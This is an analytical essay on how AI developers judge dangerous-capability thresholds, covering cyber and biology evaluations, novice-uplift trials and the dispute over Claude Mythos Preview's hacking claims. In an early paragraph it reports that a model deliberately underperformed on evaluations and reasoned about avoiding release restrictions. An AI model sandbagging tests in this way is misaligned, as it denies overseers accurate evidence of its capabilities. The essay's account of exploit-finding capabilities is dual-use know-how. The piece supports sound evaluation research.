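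OpenAI described success on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. Its test ranges had fewer distractions than a real network and no defenders who might notice an intruder. OpenAI therefore wrote of the model that "we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities", but applied the safeguards anyway.

Irregular, an outside security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated network attacks. The model succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not treated as High. The older model also did better at finding and exploiting flaws, by 80% to 72%, although Irregular ran the two with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. These results count against the High claim but don't refute it, because a model needs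 to meet only one of the definition's two alternatives.

OpenAI did rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, where the threshold is performing as well as a capable mid-career research engineer. The model did about as well as its predecessors on one test and slightly worse on the other. But the same document includes a finding by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that a near-final version sometimes sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain doing so. In some cases it wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this does not correct for deliberately wrong answers. Apollo did not report sandbagging on the self-improvement tests, so its finding lowers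 confidence in that negative result but does not overturn it.

### GPT-6 Astra

The case of GPT-6 Astra began in the same way but ended with a positive finding. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is much higher than the High threshold, and a model can meet it in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits, all without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A High designation requires safeguards before release, and a Critical one also requires them during development.

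On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached this view the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, but gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it still described the evidence as preliminary.

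On 1 September, OpenAI changed its wording and this time described some of the evidence. "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold," it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed only between June and August. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

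In expert-led tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it found a way to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI did not date the individual tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of this it already knew on 7 August. The newer benchmark includes flaws disclosed as late as August, so OpenAI probably finished it between the two announcements. OpenAI has not published what else changed in that time.

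The published evidence is much stronger than in the earlier cases, because Astra did the dangerous thing itself, on real software and without harming anyone. But it doesn't cover the whole definition. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. The threshold also requires the work to happen without human intervention, whereas OpenAI said in its summary only that no person guides each step. Whether the work met that requirement depends on whether the experts only chose the targets or also steered the model away from dead ends, which OpenAI did not specify.

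Irregular also tested the model, and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict OpenAI, but the two may have used different targets, since "hardened" has no agreed scale. Irregular's result also bears mainly on whole attacks, while OpenAI's examples are exploits, and either would be enough. The failure of other attacks does not disprove a working exploit against a hardened browser, though Irregular's result does challenge the word "many".

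The positive designation came only 25 days after "cannot rule out". In biology, OpenAI was still treating its models as High on a precautionary basis in February 2026, seven months after ChatGPT agent. This is partly because evaluators can safely test an attack on a browser but not a biological weapon. A company that can't rule out the danger in biology may therefore remain uncertain for a long time.

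### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 treat known and novel chemical and biological weapons separately. Anthropic accepts that the models can help with known weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1, but judges that they have not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It drew a roughly similar line for Opus 4 in 2025, when it could not rule out significant help for people with basic training but did rule out substantial help for state programmes, for example with new designs. The tests behind the 2025 judgement show why evidence about novel weapons is harder to get.

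For known weapons, Deloitte could compare a plan with the steps that experts know are necessary, and SecureBio could compare virology answers with those of working virologists. There is no such reference for a novel weapon, so Anthropic used SecureBio's questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms as a proxy. Opus 4 averaged 45%, close to Sonnet 3.7's 41%, and Anthropic took this as weak evidence that Opus 4 had not advanced much.

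SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10% on these questions, so both models would have been far above a cut-off based on expert performance. Anthropic instead compared Opus 4 with an earlier model, and warned that this practice can have a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. OpenAI cited the same danger to justify treating ChatGPT agent as High. Anthropic responded by declining to use the test as strong evidence of safety.

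Two further sources of evidence supported the negative judgement. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model scored clearly below the level that would have caused concern. Some high scores on these tasks came from models finding published results, which shows little about whether they could invent something. A biosecurity expert also spent two days with versions of Opus 4 and found them about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Similarly, the experts who probed OpenAI's ChatGPT agent found that it gave no significant help with novel threats beyond what existing resources offered.

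Opus 4 was probably not close to the higher threshold, because several methods agreed and none found a large advance. The same evidence would only weakly support a claim that a model fell just short of the threshold, because one expert working for two days can try only a small part of what a skilled team might try over months.

A company can also avoid repeating its tests by comparing a new model with an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low risk from misaligned behaviour. The reasoning is sensible, but any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the assessment of the newer model.

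### Who has to prove what

The policy that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, and has since replaced, required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if, as Anthropic explained, the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore had to adopt the protections when tests were inconclusive, but could remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

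The main commitment in OpenAI's framework applies to models that "reach" a threshold. Read literally, this means that someone must show a model is dangerous before the commitment applies. In practice, OpenAI has treated inconclusive results much as Anthropic did, but it presents this as a choice. It "decided to treat" ChatGPT agent as High and took "a precautionary approach" with GPT-5.3-Codex. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Because OpenAI presents its caution as a choice, outsiders would find it harder to object if the company one day made the opposite choice on similar evidence.

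The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets signatories define their own levels of risk but asks them to allow a safety margin for uncertainty in their evaluations. They may go ahead only once they have judged the risks acceptable. This is closer to Anthropic's 2025 rule, since the developer has to justify that the risks are acceptable. Unlike under that rule, the developer judges the risk with safeguards in place, so it can respond to an inconclusive capability test by showing that the safeguards would work even if the model had the dangerous capability.

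California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets no passing score and does not specify which conclusion should prevail when tests are inconclusive. Large developers must publish how they set and assess their own thresholds, and must release summaries of their risk assessments with new models. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could in principle have to justify announcing a dangerous capability that it had merely failed to rule out, or announcing safety on the same evidence.

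### When a precaution is mistaken for a finding

News reports often drop the companies' careful wording. When ChatGPT agent came out, Fortune (2025) reported that the High label meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance and enable them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence of this. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) kept the "might" and "could" in its text, but not in its headline. The companies are partly to blame. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on the same day that OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had reached that level.

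Someone who believes that OpenAI established a biological danger in July 2025 may treat every later model as confirmation of it, even though several of the announcements are based on the same unresolved doubt. The underlying tests may not be able to resolve that doubt. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become too easy for current models, so a pass is now weak evidence of danger.

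A more cynical criticism is that the labels are advertising. A warning that a model may be too powerful also promotes it to customers as powerful, and companies usually issue these warnings when they launch a product. The safeguards can also be hard to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, an essay on OpenAI's safety claims, criticizes the company for not saying whether it had put its own High security controls in place. The essay adds that the standard is so vague that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

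This criticism has more force when the precaution places little burden on the company. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The label did not cause all of the delay, since OpenAI had also paused some training because of the Hugging Face breach. Still, these measures were a heavy burden to take on for publicity, and the published exploits are evidence of real ability whatever the company's motives were.

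The main argument for precaution is that the alternative could be much worse. A company that waits for proof that a novice can make a biological weapon may get that proof only when a novice makes one. In *Risky Business*, the nuclear security organisation NTI called the ChatGPT agent decision a significant step and described OpenAI as a company that saw a risk and put safety first. NTI did not claim that OpenAI had proved the danger. On the precautionary view, Anthropic was right to protect Opus 4 even if the model was harmless.

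The argument that danger could not be ruled out defends the decision to adopt safeguards, while critics mostly object to what people later say about that decision, so both can be right. The companies could answer much of the criticism by stating each time which result would lead them to withdraw the label. Anthropic partly did this with Opus 4 when it said that it was still testing and might return to the lower level of protection, but it did not say how low a score would justify doing so.

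## Biology questions, laboratory trials and conflicting results

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the person or model taking the test has to pick out all the true ones. Guessing rarely works, because a list of four statements allows 16 possible answers and a list of ten allows 1,024. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists answered about 22% of the questions correctly. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any help except colleagues and language models. In 2025 the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities.

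Models outscored experts on similar tests. On questions about handling human pathogens, models from mid-2025 averaged 41% and experts 31%. On basic techniques of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% and experts 33%. This was a quick change from the results Luca Righetti cited in his 2024 essay on dangerous capability tests, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In that earlier work, by the start-up FutureHouse, models did much worse than doctoral researchers at diagnosing faulty protocols. But the questions were different, and the researchers could use tools while the models could not, so some of the apparent progress may come from differences between the tests.

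These scores don't show how much of the models' ability an amateur can put to use. Two studies from February 2026 tested this, one at a computer and one in a laboratory.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and internet access and tasks with internet access only. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for a virology question to 13 hours for the longest task. People with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

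Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it, since 17% is less than four times 5%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22% for experts. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, but they had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what an amateur can do with AI and plenty of time than of how that amateur would compare with a specialist given equal time.

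The novices also didn't use much of the help they had. On the molecular biology questions they scored 25% with AI, about half what the best model scored by itself. Most of them tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when the models disagreed. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may well discard the good one. The novices with AI were also overconfident, since they were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

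AI gave no benefit on one task, a long virology exercise. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper that the exercise was based on, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model. If so, a good part of the uplift elsewhere came from finding and explaining published information. But this is only one task, and the organisers accidentally left part of it out of the instructions.

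The study has other weaknesses. All the results on written questions come from the same ten people, who knew when they had AI. They were mostly hourly staff with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but perhaps also little reason to persist without AI. Still, the gap on most tasks was too wide for these problems to explain easily. The models' safeguards also did little to hinder participants, since about 90% of those with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

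Some biological work at a computer depends on specialised software that usually takes expertise to run. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested whether AI agents could use such software themselves. Many of the seven models scored around 80% on questions about which tool performs a given function, but all of them did worse when the question placed the tool in a realistic design task. Refusals and content filters explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

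The agents then had to operate two tools, one that predicts how proteins might evade immunity and one that designs proteins. They often succeeded, but most could not do so every time, and many failures came from mishandling data or making other errors when working alone. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make such tools easier for non-experts to use and that more targeted tests are warranted. The results show that agents can score lower on realistic tasks than on questions, even when the tasks require no laboratory work. The tests cover the first stages of using a tool, so they don't show that an agent could produce a dangerous design.

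### Novices in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 people from the Boston area, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Righetti was a senior author, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund it. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

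Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus participants made was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

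Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose as their main measure how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Success rate with AI divided by rate without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
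| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The main result depends on so few people that one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. Because few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

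Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They put the probability that AI helped at about 85%. The trial therefore doesn't show a large effect, because the best estimate is modest and no effect is still plausible, but it doesn't exclude a moderate effect such as a doubling.

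Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had planned in advance. It would be wrong to multiply 1.4 by itself for each of the core tasks. The same statistical model directly estimates the ratio for completing all three at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Ratios also look small when many people succeed without help. Over half of the internet group grew cells, so AI could have raised that rate to at most 1.8 times its level, even if everybody who had AI succeeded.

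Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be worrying. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers choose that size beforehand and, if they find no significant difference, test whether the effect is reliably smaller. It uses a fivefold improvement as an example. The intervals in Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis end far below five, which is some reassurance for someone who would worry only about a fivefold effect, but not for someone who would worry about a doubling.

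The AI group did make more progress along the way. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of the others. The difference was statistically significant, though it was one of several comparisons. The trial can't show whether, with another two months, the people with AI would have turned their lead into finished work or remained stuck at the same late stages.

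A smaller study points in the same direction but adds little evidence. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished the three-day procedure. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

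If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped people who got stuck, so the study doesn't show how many would have finished without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat it as a pilot and give more weight to what they saw people do. An earlier version of the set-up used a model with vision and speech, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The later text-based version seemed to avoid this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

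### Why better answers gave so little help at the bench

The two larger studies used models of the same generation, and in several cases the same models, so the models' age can't explain why novices gained so much more at the computer than in the laboratory. Their age does limit what can be concluded from either study about current systems. By the time the laboratory trial appeared, all three companies had released newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

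Hands-on skill is a better explanation. A good written description of sterile technique doesn't show someone how to hold a flask, and people recognise healthy cells more easily after seeing some. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

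This explanation doesn't fit all the results, though. Specialists had expected growing cells to depend most on learning from a mentor, yet most people in both groups managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and there the models failed at something that looks more like a written test. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to submit correct ones. Bad advice was therefore part of the obstacle, and the novices lacked the knowledge to recognise it.

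An expert might have spotted the errors and asked again. Written tests don't measure this difficulty, because experts write the questions and include the relevant details. Zhang and colleagues' novices usually did worse than the models they were using, which fits the same pattern. If better users would get more out of the models, the laboratory trial understates the danger from someone with scientific training. Only 22 of its 153 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, so the trial provides little evidence about the trained user named in Anthropic's threshold for Claude Opus 4.

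Practice with AI might also matter. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though some problems are much easier to show than to describe. People who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this is weak evidence that skill with AI doesn't matter, because heavy users may have been the ones having trouble.

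Part of the disagreement is statistical. The effects behind "four times more accurate" and "no significant difference" could be closer than those headlines suggest, since the interval from the computer study starts at 2.63 and the pooled interval from the laboratory ends at 2.62. The closeness of those two numbers has no special meaning, because the tasks were different and the figures measure slightly different things. The effects could also be far apart, with AI helping a great deal with written answers and not at all at the bench, because low completion rates left the laboratory result so uncertain.

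On present evidence, a model's success on written biology tests is a poor predictor of how much it will help a novice in a laboratory. The models that outscored most virologists on written tests probably gave novices some help in the laboratory, but much less than their scores would suggest. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would help novices much, though a low score is still useful evidence that it would not.

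This would change if an amateur didn't have to do the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post comparing the two larger studies, considers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Hands-on skill would then matter much less, and good written answers would matter more. The novice would need to find a laboratory willing to do the work, and that laboratory could check the order. Neither study tested this arrangement, so the written results don't show that it is dangerous, and the weak laboratory results offer little reassurance that it is safe.

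### A test that would persuade a sceptic

Righetti's 2024 essay argues that because locking down a model or pausing its development is so costly, the evidence for doing so should be strong enough to convince people who doubt the danger. He cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Righetti would begin with a test that even a sceptic would accept and work backwards to something practical, instead of making easy tests gradually harder.

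Righetti's example is the trial described earlier, in which amateurs try to make a relatively harmless virus. They would have to find and adapt the method, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' checks, all without human help. To keep people safe, he would allow the trial to use a defective virus that causes mild, treatable symptoms at worst, have an expert supervise, and leave the most dangerous steps to a trusted team working with the police. He cares most that people agree beforehand on which result would justify strong action.

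The laboratory trial he later helped run came closer to this than any written test, but it left out much of what a sceptic would ask about. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and separated them so that nobody had to use the product of one in the next. Even a large success for the AI group would not have shown whether an amateur could set up a laboratory and complete the whole project.

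Some of those omissions were made for ethical reasons. Hong and colleagues chose tasks whose materials were biologically unrelated to each other, so that completing all of them would not produce anything dangerous. A more realistic trial would lose some of that protection. It would also teach strangers to do something that the organisers hope few people can do, and a positive result would advertise that AI makes it easier. Having a trusted team do the dangerous steps instead reduces the problem, but a sceptic could then object that the participants never did the difficult part.

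Cost is a bigger problem than Righetti's sketch suggests, because a hard test needs many participants. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, and the aim is a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. By the statistical standard Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, each group would need about 350 people. At the $50,000 per person that Righetti proposed, grants for all 700 would total $35 million. A trial with only a hundred people could persuade sceptics if AI had a dramatic effect, but finding no effect would be weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

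Counting intermediate steps gets more information from each participant. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments, each of which participants can attempt even if they failed the one before, and they care more about where AI helps than about statistical significance. This makes a trial cheaper and shows which obstacles a model removes. But the more a conclusion depends on intermediate steps, the more it relies on the kind of partial evidence that Righetti wanted to get away from.

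Delay would remain a problem even with unlimited money. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, too late to inform a decision about releasing the models it used. A trial can still inform later decisions, since newer models usually have at least the abilities of older ones. If a 2025 model had greatly helped amateurs, that would be reason enough to worry about a 2026 model without repeating the trial. A negative result goes out of date much faster, because a newer model may be able to give help that the older one couldn't.

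Righetti's test could also miss a danger because it measures the average participant. If 1,000 people attempted the three core tasks under the conditions of the laboratory trial, about 66 would succeed with only the internet, based on the observed rate. If AI multiplied that rate by 1.32, about 87 would succeed, or about 155 at the top of the interval. These people would have made something harmless in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped, so the figures don't predict attacks. But a modest uplift can add many successes when enough people try. People could also keep trying for longer than eight weeks, or pay someone to teach them the manual skills.

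The same calculation raises doubt about the value of AI safeguards, because most of those successes would happen without AI. If both groups in a gold-standard trial did well, the danger would be real, but restricting models would do little to reduce it. Money might then be better spent on checks by suppliers and laboratories.

Two proposals aim to keep the benefits of large trials without repeating them for every model. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a consortium run one or more large laboratory studies to find exactly where AI helps people, then develop quick tests of those specific tasks for later models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests a statistical formula that predicts uplift in people from a model's benchmark scores, with new human trials only for spot checks or when the formula predicts a worrying result. Both proposals depend on a stable relationship between written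 tests and practical results. To estimate that relationship, researchers would need trials of several models with different scores. The laboratory trial provides only one uncertain data point, because it let participants switch freely among many models and compared them as a group with the internet.

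## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over its hacking ability

Hacking is easier to test safely than biology, but the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview has still largely been about partial tests. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make it generally available. Within two days, a security company replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same work.

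The dispute concerns three abilities that are easy to confuse, though a system can be good at one and poor at another. Finding a flaw means noticing a programming mistake that an attacker could use. Building an exploit means writing an attack that uses the flaw, for example to take control of the computer. Attacking a network means moving from one machine to the next until the attacker reaches a goal, often using stolen passwords and badly configured software as well as exploits.

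### What Anthropic claimed

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access to the model to secure their software, and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover their use of it.

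In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic's researchers put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, asked it in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and let it run the program to test its guesses. They gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 in total. These runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

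The clearest public example of an exploit used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. With no help after the initial request, Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an attack that gave an outsider full control of a server. It also combined up to four Linux flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. But it failed to turn any Linux flaw into an attack from another computer, even after several thousand scans. Anthropic's researchers helped it develop its most serious browser attacks from what it had built alone.

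Carlini and colleagues also mention engineers with no formal security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is relevant to claims about amateurs, but Carlini and colleagues don't say how many such requests failed.

Anthropic's claim about whole networks was more modest. In the model's system card, Anthropic cited outside testers and concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture" without human help. In the same testers' trials, the model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an environment meant to confine a program).

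### What outsiders could check

In April, outsiders could check only a small part of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic described only a few. For some of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document it had not released. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the fingerprint to check that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Until then, the fingerprints prove very little, because the files behind them could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

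The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if this held for the rest, they would have more than a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic was sending its most serious findings to the contractors first, so the 198 may not be representative of the rest.

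In a widely repeated result, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts. The 181 came from 250 trials, and according to Anthropic's system card, almost every success relied on the same two flaws. This is evidence that the model could reliably exploit a good flaw, but not that it could exploit 181 different ones. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

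The published examples still establish that Mythos Preview can sometimes find serious flaws in important software and sometimes exploit them. Maintainers have fixed the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, both of which had gone unnoticed for well over a decade. The examples don't show how often the model succeeds, or whether other models could have done the same.

### AISLE's challenge

AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, so it has an interest in showing that nobody needs Anthropic's restricted model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports that he isolated the flawed code from Anthropic's examples and showed it to much smaller models. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion of its parameters, or weights, at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

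The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model recovered the whole chain of reasoning behind it and another recovered part. The other six did worse, and one classified the code as secure, although it had rated the FreeBSD flaw perfectly. Fort concludes that skill at security is "jagged", meaning that it varies from task to task and doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price. He thinks the model matters less than the system around it, which chooses where to look and checks the answers.

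Fort acknowledged the limits of the experiment. "These are not end-to-end autonomous repo-scale discovery tests," he wrote. The models received the right function, often with hints about what to consider, instead of having to search an entire codebase, and they could not run code. They discussed how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and some of their suggestions looked plausible, but Fort did not test whether any worked. No model proposed the method that Mythos Preview had used to get around the main practical obstacle.

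Fort left out the search, which is a large part of the work. An operating system has a huge number of functions, and someone looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know which of them contain one, or whether any do. Fort replies that a well-designed system would narrow the search and present the model with small pieces of code anyway. This is a reasonable defence, since AISLE's and Anthropic's systems both work that way. But a system that presents every piece of code in turn also presents many that have no flaws, and the model has to recognise those too.

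A reader soon gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the repaired code three times through each of six models. Only one model called it safe every time, and the models falsely reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs (67%). They had found the real flaw in every run on the original code.

At these rates, a reported flaw is weak evidence of a real one. If one function in a thousand were flawed, a model that performed this way would flag it along with about 666 sound ones, and someone would have to check them all. The false-positive rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function closely resembles a flawed one and Fort thinks his prompt nudged the models towards finding something. Even so, the results weaken the "eight out of eight" as evidence that the small models matched what Mythos Preview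 did. Fort published the results prominently and argues that they strengthen his case for the surrounding system, which has to catch such errors.

### Looking through a whole file

Semgrep, another company that sells tools for finding flaws, ran a test closer to the real task. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers gave five models the entire file containing each flaw, with a simple request to find the vulnerability. Three were leading commercial models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the other two were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts per file.

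Most attempts to find the flaws in the full files failed. Of 40 attempts on the OpenBSD file, one named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the problem. Another ten mentioned the function but put a different one first. Of 40 attempts on the FreeBSD file, two named the right function first, and none fully explained the problem. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the single function, all three commercial models recognised the FreeBSD problem every time but did not describe its full extent. Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in one of eight attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in all eight.

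Hints seem to explain part of the difference from AISLE's results. DeepSeek R1 recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all of Fort's runs. Semgrep gave a version of the same model the same function with less guidance, and it succeeded in at most half of its runs. Semgrep complains that AISLE had described how the flaw worked, after which a model could reliably "find" it.

But Semgrep's test doesn't show that older models can't find these flaws. By the earlier reasoning about zero successes, a model that fails eight times out of eight could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would usually fail all eight attempts but would very probably succeed at least once in a thousand. Anthropic's model could also experiment with the running software, while Semgrep describes only a simple prompt. However,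 Semgrep's researchers had already chosen the right file, which made the task easier than Anthropic's.

### A search with older models

The best evidence that other models can do the searching appeared in August 2026 on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Niels Provos, a security practitioner who had added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, built a system called IronCurtain and directed it at that code. In IronCurtain, a coordinating agent sends specialised agents to examine code, form hypotheses and test them, and records everything in a journal.

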